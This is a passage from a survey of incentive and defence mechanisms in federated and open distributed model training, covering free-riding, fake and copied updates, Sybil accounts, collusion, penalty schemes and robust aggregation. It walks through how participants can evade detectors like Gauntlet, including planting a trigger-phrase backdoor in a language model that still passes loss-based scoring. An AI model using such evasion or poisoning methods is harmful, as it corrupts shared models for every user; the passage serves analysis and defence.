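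Karimireddy and colleagues describe a version of this scheme for when the server's only information about a participant's cost of contributing is that it is either high or low. The participant can contribute less and get a weaker model, or contribute more and get the full one. The weaker model has to be bad enough that a low-cost participant won't pretend to have high costs. An honest high-cost participant may therefore get a worse model than the group could give it.

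*FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) uses money to make honesty each participant's best strategy. Participants pay penalties if they don't use the expected amount of data, and compete for rewards funded by one another's payments. This gets each participant to use as much data as it would alone. In the example, that would be 100,000 records in total, with an accuracy of 0.89. The scheme assumes that participants don't collude or know one another's costs, and it doesn't deal with malicious updates.

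Ignoring private costs can lead to a worse outcome than catastrophic free-riding. *Paid with Models* (2024) proves that if participants can't see one another's costs and have nothing to fall back on, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes. Asking participants for their private information isn't enough. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (2024) shows that a collaboration can collapse when its rules depend on what participants report about themselves and they are free to lie.

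The rule also treats all records as interchangeable, but participants often need accuracy on different kinds of cases, as Procaccia and colleagues point out. A hospital with unusual patients might contribute a small number of records that are very valuable to others, but a rule based on quantity would give it a poor model. The same hospital might gain little from the pooled model, so withholding it would be a weak threat. Shapley values handle differences in usefulness better, but they require someone to measure that usefulness.

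Contributors can easily fake the number of records they contribute when the server never sees the records, a case that Karimireddy and colleagues leave out. Someone who could invent 26,080 records at no cost would get the full model and a utility of 0.91, so the rule depends on how well the group checks that contributions are real.

### When the full model gets out

Accuracy shaping also requires a server that can withhold the better model from participants who haven't earned it. In the standard federated loop, a free-rider could leave just before the end with a nearly finished model, so the server has to send participants different versions throughout training.

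A server can't give better models to those who contribute more when everyone receives the same model. Sagduyu (2022), in *Free-Rider Games for Federated Learning with Selfish Clients in NextG Wireless Networks*, studies this case with radio sensors that all receive the model in one broadcast. In an example with two sensors, accuracy is 0.5 if neither takes part in training, 0.8 if one does and 0.9 if both do. If a sensor's utility is the model's accuracy, minus 0.2 when it takes part, there is an equilibrium in which each sensor free-rides half the time.

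Publishing the weights has the same effect as full sharing. If the ten participants expect the finished model to appear on a public hub, each expects to get it whether they contribute 26,080 records or none. The total contribution then falls to 10,000 records, and the participants never build the model with an accuracy of 0.91.

One recipient can do the same damage by passing on a copy. An outsider working alone has a utility of 0.65. A free copy of the full model would raise that to 0.91, so the outsider would pay up to 0.26 for one. Making the copy costs the seller almost nothing. A seller that competes with the buyer may prefer to keep its lead, but the buyer needs only one willing seller. With ten possible sellers, the price is likely to fall towards zero, and people who expect a cheap copy have little reason to contribute.

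*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) makes the same point about networks that earn money by letting people query a jointly trained model. Once one participant has all the weights, it can run the model outside the network, and the network can no longer exclude people who don't pay. Accuracy shaping is especially vulnerable to this because every participant receives the full model when it works. A group that uses accuracy shaping needs either contracts that recipients have reason to honour or a technical way to let them use the model without holding its weights.

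Repeated cooperation depends less on keeping finished models private, because it deters cheating with the prospect of worse models in the future. The participants can publish each finished model and still stop contributing to the next one if somebody cheats. But they must be able to see who contributed, and they must care enough about future models to keep doing the work while outsiders use the results for free.

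## Checking that a contribution is real

Rewarding contributions gives people a reason to fake them. Fakes are hard to detect in federated learning because the server can check only the updates, and participants can use the current model to make convincing fake updates.

### Why empty updates pass

Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, explain why a participant without data can return something close to the model it received. In the example of the two hospitals, their updates together raise a weight from 1.0 to 1.1. If a free-rider joins, claims as many records as both hospitals combined, and returns the weight unchanged, the new average is 1.05. The model has moved half as far, but in the right direction, and the hospitals will move it further in the next round. Fraboni and colleagues prove, for a simplified description of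 training, that the model still ends up on average where honest participants alone would have taken it.

They tested this with five honest participants and enough free-riders to make up about 15%, 50% or 90% of the claimed data. When the task was to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, final accuracy was within the normal range in all three cases. Training was slightly slower at 50%, and at 90% it was too slow to finish in a reasonable number of rounds.

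Fraboni and colleagues also disguised the empty updates with random noise. They made the noise about as large as the change between the first two versions of the model, then shrank it over time.

Outlier tests miss these fakes because they flag updates that are far from the rest. A free-rider's update barely differs from the current model, so it may look more ordinary than an honest one. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) reports an extreme case in which one of 100 participants sent small random numbers. The test used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, usually with larger errors on unusual items. It reconstructed the free-rider's update more accurately than anyone else's, probably because the fake numbers varied so little.

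Lin and colleagues also describe a more convincing fake, in which a free-rider subtracts one version of the model from the next to get the average of everyone's updates from the previous round, then submits that average as its own update. Since this average comes from real training, it is unlikely to reduce the model's accuracy on a server's test data. To catch it, Lin and colleagues built a detector that also measures how widely the numbers in an update vary. They assumed that free-riders never train and don't collude.

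### Looking for traces of training

Later detection methods look for evidence that training took place. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier methods can become much less effective when more than 20% of participants are free-riders. In the paper's method, participants record how often each weight in one layer changes sharply during local training, and send this record with the update. Honest participants' records resemble one another and differ from those of free-riders. The server then builds a separate model for each group, a crude form of accuracy shaping in which free-riders receive a model built only from their own fake updates.

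In tests on five datasets, this method was about 1.4 times as effective as earlier defences. It is meant to work even when 50% to 90% of participants are free-riders. But participants produce the records, so the method depends on free-riders being unable to forge them. It did withstand an attack adapted to evade it.

*FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) checks contributions using techniques that attackers developed to extract private data. If an update can reveal that a certain record was in the training set, it can also reveal that training took place. The server gives participants a small set of examples, 100 by default, to include in their training, then checks whether their models have learned from those examples. It can instead use a participant's update to estimate the mix of labels in their data, which requires no extra training.

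Recasens and colleagues found that these methods catch fakes that simple statistics miss, particularly when participants have similar data. A fake is easier to hide when their data differ, because honest updates then differ too.

This only works if the server can inspect individual updates. That conflicts with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets a server compute the sum of the updates without access to any single one. Recasens and colleagues suggest using two servers, one that can identify who sent each update and another that receives the updates without names. This protects participants only if the two servers don't share their information.

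### How Gauntlet scores an update

Faking is easier in an open network, where anyone can join and everyone can see the updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a scoring system they used to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Participants needed no approval and earned tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain network. In each round, a computer called a validator does the following:

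1. It runs quick checks on many participants. An update must arrive on time and in the right format, and a sample of the participant's weights must be within about three training steps of the validator's. Each time a participant fails, its score falls by a quarter.
2. It picks five participants at random and measures the model's loss on random text before and after applying each one's update. A good update lowers the loss.
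3. It ranks the five by how much they lowered the loss and adjusts their long-term ratings, using a system made for multiplayer games. The loss figures vary too much between rounds to compare directly, but the ranking within a round is more reliable.
4. It also measures each update on text that it assigned to that participant for the round. If the update helps more on this text than on random text, the participant gets +1, and otherwise −1. The validator keeps a running average of these results.
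5. It multiplies each participant's rating by its running average. The 15 participants with the highest scores then have their updates added to the model, all with equal weight.

The fourth step exposes copying. A participant could download someone else's update and submit it as its own before the deadline. The copy would lower the loss on random text and rank well. But the original author trained on different text, so the copy should lower the loss more on the copier's assigned text than on random text only about half the time. The copier's running average, and therefore its score, would be close to 0. An honest participant whose update lowers the loss more on its assigned text 80% of the time would average 0.6. The same step should catch a free-rider who resends the previous round's average.

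After the 20,000-round run, Lidin and colleagues compared the open model with one of the same size that they trained conventionally for the same number of steps. On three standard tests, the open model scored 51.0, 71.4 and 59.2, and the conventional one scored 51.0, 71.9 and 58.9. In the first half of the run, the open model learned faster per round than the conventional one, which suggests that participants were processing extra text to earn more. The two models may have trained on different amounts of data, since the open model used an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens (word fragments) and the conventional one used 120 billion.

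These results show that strangers working for payment can train a competent model, but not how many participants tried to cheat or how many of them Gauntlet caught. In controlled simulations, Lidin and colleagues checked that a participant with twice as much data rose in the ratings and that one three rounds behind dropped. Neither simulation involved copying or sabotage.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may not affect the score, and that a participant can send one damaging update before its score falls. They rescale all updates to the same size so that one huge update can't overwhelm the rest. But the validator measures the loss for only five participants per round, so a participant among the top 15 goes at least three rounds between these tests on average.

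The validators may also free-ride. Bittensor pays several validators to score contributors, but Learn Bittensor's *weight copying in bittensor* explains that a validator can copy the others' scores and collect its reward without evaluating anyone. Poor contributors then last longer, and good new ones take longer to gain recognition.

### When one party runs several accounts

Sybil identities are accounts that one party runs while posing as several participants. Gauntlet's payment formula discourages them. It subtracts the lowest score from every score, squares the results to get each account's weight, and divides the payment in proportion to the weights. Suppose an account's score is proportional to its computing power and the lowest score is zero. One account with ten processors gets a weight of 10² = 100, while ten accounts with one processor each get 1² = 1, or 10 in total, so the party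 earns more by using a single account.

The benefit of splitting processors across accounts depends on how quickly the score grows with computing power. An update trained on ten times as much data is rarely ten times as good. If the score grows with the square root of computing power, ten processors in one account score about 3.2, which gives a weight of 10, the same as ten separate accounts. If the score grows more slowly, the separate accounts have more total weight.

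Someone with ten accounts may also be able to get around the assigned-text test by training one update on all ten assigned texts, then uploading slightly altered copies under each name. Each copy should do better on its account's text than on random text, so all ten would pass. Each account could then earn a weight of 100, giving the owner 1,000 for work that should have earned 100. To catch this, the validator would need to compare the updates with one another.

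Squaring also affects only payments. The top 15 accounts have equal influence on the model, however far apart their scores are. An attacker who wants to change the model could therefore get more than half of the total weight by running eight accounts that score well enough to reach the top 15.

### Later open runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used Gauntlet to train a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Membership was open but expensive, because participants needed at least eight high-end Nvidia B200 processors. The model was roughly as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023. It scored higher than Llama 2 on a broad knowledge test (67.1 to 65.6) but lower on a common-sense test (80.6 to 84.3).

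On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs included, so Gauntlet left out about 31%. Some of the excluded updates may have been attempts to cheat, since Gauntlet excludes suspected copies. But it also excludes weak or faulty updates, and it never accepts more than 20 per round. The participation figures don't separate these reasons, so we can't use them to work out how common cheating was.

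At least 70 different accounts contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues call this the minimum number of participants because accounts can change hands. But one party can also own several accounts, so the number of independent participants could be below 70.

The operators prepared for people to game the rewards. *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site TAO Daily, reports that they withheld half of participants' rewards during the 72-billion-parameter run. Afterwards they switched to a contest in which they withhold 95% of rewards, or all of them if they detect an exploit. These measures don't show that anyone actually gamed the rewards.

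*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an open training run that relied on controlling participants' software instead of scoring their updates. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model. An admission service run by the company Pluralis verified each newcomer's software package. Each machine held one of seven slices of the model, so a free-rider couldn't get the whole model just by joining.

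Machines working on the same slice periodically combined their weights into an average, which only Pluralis's own machines calculated. A new machine with outdated weights spent 500 steps catching up before its weights were included in the average. The model learned almost as well as one trained conventionally, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

That is good evidence that the system can cope with unreliable participants, but weaker evidence that it can cope with dishonest ones. Each machine reports how many examples it has processed, and this number determines its weight in the average. A participant who altered the software after being admitted could gain influence by overstating the number, as in ordinary federated averaging.

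### Scoring participants against one another

Gauntlet needs test data and someone to run the tests honestly, but a group of hospitals may have no test set that they all trust. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues propose scoring participants by how well their reports agree in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (May 2026).

In the version for model updates, a participant's report is a list showing whether its training raised or lowered each weight. The server pairs two participants and compares their reports:

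1. It chooses a weight and gives one point if both participants moved it in the same direction.
2. It chooses two other weights, one from each participant's report, and subtracts a point if their directions match.
3. It repeats this for many weights and averages the results.

Subtracting points for matches between unrelated weights removes the reward for agreeing by chance. Two participants who report "up" for every weight would always match, but they would lose a point for every point they gained.

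Suppose honest participants identify the best direction for a weight 80% of the time, and up and down are equally common. Two honest participants agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of weights. Unrelated weights match 50% of the time, so each participant earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Someone who sends random directions earns 0 on average. Someone who reverses every direction agrees with an honest partner 32% of the time and earns −0.18.

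An older method, correlated agreement, uses everyone's reports to estimate which answers tend to occur together, then rewards those combinations. A participant who reverses every direction can earn the full reward because the reversed answers are still closely related to the honest ones. The new method avoids this by rewarding only exact matches. It is "knowledge-free" because the server doesn't need to estimate which answers occur together.

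Witt and colleagues tested it on adapters for language models in four areas: general language, finance, medicine and programming. They paired each participant with an honest one, with these results:

| What the participant sent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| An honest update | About +0.21 to +0.45 |
| Honest directions for half of the weights, random ones for the rest | About a quarter of the honest reward |
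| Its own update from an earlier round | Part of the honest reward, and less the older the update |
| Zeros or random numbers | About 0 |
| An update with every direction reversed | About −0.37 to −0.46 |

Witt and colleagues conclude that participants have no rational reason to cheat, because honesty always earned the most. But this conclusion leaves out the cost of training. If an honest update earns 0.30 and costs 0.15 to produce, while an old one earns 0.20 at no cost, the participant gains more by sending the old one. They also didn't test Lin and colleagues' fake, in which a free-rider resends the previous round's average. Since old updates earn something, that average probably would too, even for someone with no data.

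The participants in these tests also had similar data. When Witt and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits very unevenly among five participants, the reward for honest participants fell to 0.039. If two participants' data don't overlap at all, both get no reward. Witt and colleagues consider this correct, because such participants can't check each other's work. But like a rule based on quantity, the method can give too little reward to a hospital with unusual patients, so it tests honesty better than usefulness.

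### When participants collude

If most participants reverse every direction, the rewards reverse too. In the 80% example, an honest participant paired at random earns 0.072 when 30% of the others reverse their reports. When 60% do so, it loses 0.036 and the colluders gain 0.036. Witt and colleagues prove that honesty earns more than this kind of collusion when fewer than half of participants collude. Beyond that point, the server cannot determine which group is honest.

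The proof assumes that participants' reports depend only on what they learned from their own data. Colluders could instead ignore their data and agree in advance on a random list of directions. Their reports would match every time, while reports on unrelated weights would match only half the time, so a pair of colluders would earn 0.5 each. A colluder paired with an honest participant would earn 0.

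If 30% of participants did this, the colluders would earn 0.15 on average and honest participants about 0.13. In this example, colluders earn more than honest participants once they make up about 26% of all participants. With the honest rewards from the adapter tests, that threshold would be about 30% to 47%. The server could look for suspiciously similar reports, but the colluders could add some noise and still earn more than honest participants.

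One party could reach these thresholds alone by creating multiple fake identities (a Sybil attack). Witt and colleagues suggest requiring deposits or restricting membership, and leave testing against Sybil attacks to future work. The method is therefore safer in a consortium whose members know one another than in an open network.

### Useful updates with hidden behaviour

A participant can do real training, pass all these tests, and still plant a backdoor. In Gauntlet, it could train on its assigned text and also on examples containing a trigger phrase. The validator's random text would almost never contain that phrase, so the loss would still fall and the participant would still earn its reward.

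Comparing participants' reports doesn't solve this either. If a backdoor reversed the direction of 1% of the weights in an otherwise honest update, the expected reward would fall by only about 2%. An attacker who expects to profit from the backdoor later would readily accept that loss.

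## Making false updates costly among rivals

A competitor may profit from any false update that makes the other participants' models worse, even one without a hidden trigger. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) treats this motive as a game and calculates what would make honesty each firm's best choice.

### Why rivals lie when the server only averages

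Each firm in the game has a sample of data and wants to estimate a quantity, such as the average demand for a product. It is supposed to send the server the mean of its own sample. The server averages the messages and sends everyone the result, much as federated averaging does for each weight of a model. A firm's reward is

reward = average squared error of the other firms' estimates − λ × squared error of its own

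The weight λ measures how much a firm cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors. If λ is 1, one unit of error in its own estimate cancels the gain from one unit of error in its rivals' estimates. If λ is close to 0, the firm cares almost only about increasing its rivals' errors.

Lying costs a firm no accuracy, because it can subtract the effect of its lie from the server's answer. Its rivals can protect themselves only by giving more weight to their own data and less to the server's average. Suppose ten firms would each have a squared error of 1 working alone and 0.10 if they were all honest. If they all add random noise to their messages, and each then weights its own data as well as it can, the formulas in the paper give:

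| Variance of the noise each firm adds | Weight each firm gives its own data | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.92 |

The weight never reaches 100%, because even a very noisy average contains some information. As long as firms use the average at all, their rivals gain by adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in which everyone's lies are finite.

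That proof assumes firms can lie without limit, but a real server would detect a wildly implausible message. If the variance of added noise were capped at 1, the same as the variance of honest messages, all ten firms would add the maximum. Their error would still be only 0.18, far lower than if each worked alone.

### Charging for distance from the average

To make honesty worthwhile, Dorner and colleagues charge each firm C times the squared distance between its message and the average message. The server then divides each firm's charge equally among the other firms.

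Suppose the true figure is 5, and nine of the ten firms send 5 while the other sends 15. The average is 6. The nine honest firms use 6 as their estimate, so each has a squared error of 1, and the liar gains 1. The liar knows it raised the average by 1, so its own estimate is still 5.

The liar pays C × (15 − 6)² = 81C. Each honest firm pays C × (5 − 6)² = C, and the liar receives a ninth of each of these payments, or C in total. Its net penalty is 80C, so lying is unprofitable when C exceeds 1/80. The threshold is the same for lies of any size, because doubling the lie quadruples both the gain and the penalty.

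For N firms, the theorem requires C to be above 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/3 for three firms and 1/9,800 for a hundred. The threshold falls as N grows because one liar among many moves the average only slightly but is far from it. The scheme can't work for two firms, because both are always equally far from their average and the charges cancel out.

Honest firms pay nothing on average if their data come from the same source. With ten firms, the theorem guarantees that joining is better than working alone if the others are honest and λ is above 10/81, or about 0.12. There are also equilibria in which firms lie, but Dorner and colleagues consider them unlikely because firms would find it hard to coordinate on one, and their combined reward would be lower if every λ is at least 1.

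The server still has to convert accuracy into money. If a firm values a unit of squared error among its rivals at $1 million, C has to be above $12,500. If the server underestimates the firm's gain, it will set the penalty too low.

### Paying in accuracy instead of money

A group that can't exchange money can instead penalize liars by giving them less accurate answers. In this version, the server adds random noise to the answer it sends each firm, with a variance of C times the squared distance between that firm's message and the average. In the example, the noise has a variance of 81C for the liar and C for each honest firm.

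If every firm uses the answer it receives, the liar gains 1 + C from its rivals' errors and loses λ × 81C through its own. When λ is 1, the gain and loss are equal at C = 1/80, as before. But here the threshold depends on λ, because a firm that cares less about accuracy loses less from the noise. At λ = 0.5 the threshold is about 1/40, and if λ is 1/81 or less, no amount of noise makes the loss exceed the gain.

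The original theorem had a gap. A liar can avoid the noise by ignoring the server's answer and relying on its own data. It then has nothing more to lose and can make its lie as large as it likes. Dorner and colleagues discovered this during an attempt to formalise their results with a large language model in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The corrected theorem limits how much weight a firm may give its own data:

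weight on own data < 1 − 1/√(Cλ(N − 1)²(1 + C))

The server can relax this limit by raising C, as Dorner and colleagues point out. But honest firms' samples naturally differ, so a higher C also adds more noise to their answers. For ten firms with λ = 1, the paper's formulas imply this trade-off:

| C | Limit on the weight a firm gives its own data | Squared error of an honest firm |
|---|---|---|
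| 1/80 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.55 |

At C = 1, the scheme deters all but the most self-reliant liars, though honest firms lose half the benefit of working together. Larger groups do better. A hundred firms could reach the 92% limit with C at about 0.016, and their error would rise only from 0.010 to 0.026. But noise can't deter a company that never intended to use the shared model, while a financial penalty can if the company has to pay it.

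### Penalties in neural-network training

A server can charge the same kind of penalty in every round of training. Dorner and colleagues prove that a large enough C then keeps lies as small as the server wants, but only for bowl-shaped loss functions with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. The proof also assumes that liars add only random noise and choose the amount in advance, so it doesn't cover a lender that pushes the model in a particular direction.

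The researchers tested the penalty on two neural networks. One recognised handwritten characters from the FeMNIST dataset, with each of its 3,597 writers treated as a participant, and the other judged whether tweets were positive or negative. Three randomly chosen participants sent updates at each of 10,650 steps, and a third of all participants lied by adding noise to their updates. The researchers set the noise levels themselves, then calculated which level would have earned the liars most. They counted the final model's loss as a gain for the liars and gave them no credit for accuracy.

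| | Handwriting | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when everyone was honest | 86% | 68% |
| Rise in loss caused by noise | 0.042 at noise level 9 | 0.079 at noise level 5 |
| Largest C | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Amount that 90% of honest participants stayed below at that C | 0.006 | 0.034 |

With a large enough C, adding almost no noise earned the most in both tests. On handwriting, a C of 0.00005 was enough to make noise level 9 unprofitable. Honest participants paid little in that test, but on tweets one in ten of them paid the equivalent of at least 43% of the damage that noise level 5 caused. The handwriting results are less certain above noise level 6, because at least one of the ten runs regularly broke down numerically.

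Dorner and colleagues also tried replacing the average with the median, which is less sensitive to extreme updates. This reduced the harm from a given amount of noise, but liars could do as much damage as before by adding more. The penalty still made adding noise unprofitable.

### Honest participants with unusual data

A penalty for distance can't distinguish a lie from an honest difference. Suppose nine hospitals send 5 and the tenth, which has unusual patients, honestly sends −5. The average is 4, and the tenth hospital pays 80C, the same as the liar paid for sending 15. Dorner and colleagues warn that participants who expect to be outliers may stay away, although their data could be the most useful. They recommend keeping C as low as possible and using the scheme only among firms, not individuals.

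Differences in participants' data also give them a reason to lie. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* gives an example with four participants who want the model's single weight to be 0, 1, 2 and 0.5. If all are honest, the weight settles at 1.25. If the participant who wants 0 triples its updates, the weight settles at 0.94. That participant's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the loss of the participant who wants 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

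The paper's payment depends on the size of an update instead of its distance from the average:

payment = C × (squared size of own update − average squared size of the others' updates)

The hospital that honestly sends −5 now pays nothing, because its update is the same size as everyone else's. The liar that sends 15 pays C × (225 − 25) = 200C. In tests with three participants, the payment made exaggeration unprofitable in two tasks, recognising handwriting and predicting the next character in Shakespeare. On tweets, exaggerating brought little benefit even without the payment.

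But a rival can exploit a rule based only on size. If its true figure is 5 and it sends −5, it lowers the average from 5 to 4 and pays nothing. A free-rider that sends 0 receives 25C. The size rule therefore suits partners who want the model to fit their own data, while a penalty for distance suits rivals whose honest updates should be similar.

### Rivals who invent data

Some firms lie to save money, without meaning to harm anyone. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies firms that pay for each record they collect and want to keep the sum of their squared error and collection costs low.

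Suppose there are 25 firms, each record costs 0.01, and individual records have a variance of 100. A firm working alone collects 100 records, which gives it an error of 1 and a cost of 1, for a total of 2. If the firms collect 20 records each and pool them, each firm's total falls to 0.4. But a firm that collects nothing and uses the others' 480 records has a total of only 0.21. Requiring 20 records from everyone doesn't prevent this, because a firm can submit 20 invented numbers and leave them out of its own calculation.

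Chen and colleagues propose a mechanism that checks each firm's submission against the others' data, then decides how good a dataset to return:

1. It gives the firm 20 of the other firms' records, chosen at random and unaltered.
2. It compares the mean of those 20 records with the mean of the firm's submission.
3. It adds noise to the other 460 records before returning them. The variance of the noise is at least 20 times the squared difference between the two means.

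If a firm invents numbers whose mean is 10 away from the mean of the 20 records, the noise has a variance of at least 2,000. The 460 noisy records then give no more information than 22 clean ones, and the firm's error is at least 2.4, which is higher than if it had worked alone.

Honest firms also receive some noise, because their samples differ by chance. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a Nash equilibrium and that the combined error and cost is at most twice the lowest possible. In the example, each firm's total would be at most 0.8, well below 2.

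This mechanism resembles the noisy answers of Dorner and colleagues but works without their extra assumption. A firm that ignores the returned data is working alone, and in this model it gains nothing from the others' errors. A rival that does gain from those errors could still submit false data and rely on its own real data.

The check also needs enough data from other firms. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that if only one seller provides data, no payment rule can stop that seller from making the data up. The same problem arises when one firm can collect data much more cheaply than the rest. Having that firm collect nearly all the data would be efficient, but the other firms would then have too little data to check its work.

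Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, deal with this by having some higher-cost firms collect data too. In the worst case, this raises the combined error and cost by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of firms. They also prove that no efficient mechanism of this kind can make honesty a firm's best choice whatever the others do.

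Comparing means works for data that follow a bell curve but can fail for other data. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that with yes-or-no data, a firm can improve its score by adding invented answers. The paper's alternative picks one record from the other firms' data and finds what share of those firms' remaining records fall at or below it. It then predicts that share as accurately as possible from the firm's submission and penalizes the firm by the squared error. The prediction treats the submission as genuine, so a firm can't reduce its average penalty by lying.

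Before anyone submits data, this version needs a description of which kinds of data are likely. For text and images, the researchers use a simpler version that makes honesty only approximately the best choice. They tested it on a participant that doubled its set of 500 questions by adding sentences from a small language model. The participant's average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Simpler tests, including a comparison of means, also gave the fakes a higher penalty, so this experiment doesn't show that the new method is better at catching them. A stronger language model would probably write fakes harder to detect.

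It isn't always clear whether generated data should count as fake. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) treats generated data as truthful if they add useful knowledge. A group that shares data should therefore decide in advance whether members may submit generated data.

### Training without a central server

All these schemes need someone to compare submissions and collect penalties. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) proposes payments for networks where participants exchange models directly with their neighbours.

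After each step, two neighbours compare how much each model's latest update differs from its previous one. They take each model's newest weights, subtract twice the previous weights and add the weights before those. The participant with the larger result pays the other C times the difference between the squared sizes. Suppose one participant's weight goes from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.2, which gives 1.2 − 2.2 + 1.0 = 0. If its neighbour's goes from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.5, the result is 0.3, and the neighbour pays 0.09C. Both have seen the same models, so each can check the amount.

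Chen and Wang raise C as training takes smaller steps. They prove that a participant's total gain from lying then stays finite however long training lasts, while the models still reach the best solution. The proof covers convex loss functions, a broader class than Dorner and colleagues cover, but not neural networks. Chen and Wang also criticise the earlier proof for requiring the model's weights to stay within fixed bounds, which for general problems would have to widen as training gets longer.

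In the experiments, five participants formed a ring, and two of them exaggerated their updates or added noise. Without payments, both kinds of lying raised the liars' rewards when the participants trained models to recognise handwriting or predict Shakespeare's text. With a large enough C, participants earned more by being honest than by lying, and the payments reduced the harm to the models' accuracy. Five participants are too few to show how well the scheme would work in a large network.

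Chen and Wang argue that free-riding is unprofitable under their scheme, because a participant that does no training gets a worse model and can't count on receiving payments. But their formula for a participant's reward leaves out the cost of computing. If training is expensive and the participant's own data would add little, free-riding could still be profitable.

### Collusion, outside gains and sabotage

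Dorner and colleagues expect their penalty to withstand small groups of colluders but not large ones, because a large group can move the average towards its own false messages. The ten-firm example shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose several firms send 15, tell one another about it and correct their own estimates, while the rest honestly send 5:

| Colluding firms | C needed to make the lie unprofitable |
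|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | No value is enough |

With six colluders, the honest firms pay the liars. Raising C to guard against smaller groups of colluders also makes honest firms pay more when their true figures differ from the others'. A firm whose true figure is 7 would pay 0.04 at C = 1/80 but 2.56 at C = 0.8. In a network without a server, a liar whose neighbours are all accomplices pays only them, though the accomplices may have to pay their own honest neighbours as the false changes spread.

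Gains from outside the game also raise the necessary penalty. If the lie that earned 1 in the example also helps the firm win a contract worth 19, C has to be above 20/80, or 0.25. Small lies that bring outside gains are harder to deter, because the penalty depends on the squared distance. At C = 0.25, a firm that shifts its message by 10 pays 20, but one that shifts it by 0.1 pays only 0.002. A firm could therefore face a very small penalty for planting a backdoor that needs only a small change to an update.

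The server also has to be able to collect the penalties. It could require a deposit, but at C = 0.25 a deposit of 20 covers only the penalty for the lie of 10. The penalty for a lie of 100 would be 2,000, so the server has to limit how extreme a message can be. Chen and Wang exclude participants who want to disrupt training whatever it costs them, and note that such a participant could even collect payments by sending very small updates.

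A saboteur may be willing to lose its deposit to damage the model. Robust aggregation limits how much false updates can change the model, regardless of what the sender stands to lose. Dorner and colleagues describe such methods as complementary to their penalties, and say they can reduce the effect of false updates but not eliminate it.

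## Screening updates during federated training

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme updates can't move far.

### Replacing the average

Suppose ten participants send these changes for one model weight: 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 100. The mean is 10.9, although nine of the ten are near 1. The attacker, who sent 100, can give the mean any value. Sending 41 instead, for example, would make it 5. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single participant who may send anything can do this to every rule that adds up the updates with fixed coefficients.

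Three common alternatives handle the example well:

- The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values. Here it is 1.0.
- The trimmed mean discards a set number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If it drops one at each end, the result is 1.025.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps one participant's whole update. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then picks the lowest score. With ten participants and one expected attacker, it counts seven neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.08 and the update of 100 scores about 68,500, so Krum returns 1.0.

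The median and trimmed mean treat each weight separately, so an attacker can change every weight by an amount too small to notice, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes. In an adapter with 16.8 million weights, shifting each one by 0.001 moves the whole adapter a distance of about 4.1. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of both rules can grow with the square root of the number of weights.

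Krum compares whole updates, but it discards every update except one. MultiKrum instead averages several of the updates with the lowest scores.

### What the theory guarantees

A robust rule keeps its result close to the average of the honest updates. How close depends on how much the honest updates differ from one another:

squared error ≤ κ × variance of the honest updates

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz et al., 2026) studies the smallest κ that always works for a given rule. If f of n participants are dishonest, κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for any rule. This limit grows without bound as the dishonest share approaches one half, and beyond that point no rule can guarantee any κ.

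A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose one participant sends 0, eight send 1 and one sends 2, and the server is told that one of the ten is lying. The honest average is 8/9 if the 2 is false and 10/9 if the 0 is false. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases and must give the same answer, so in at least one case it is wrong by 1/9 or more. The squared error is then at least 1/8 of the honest variance, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 10 and f = 1.

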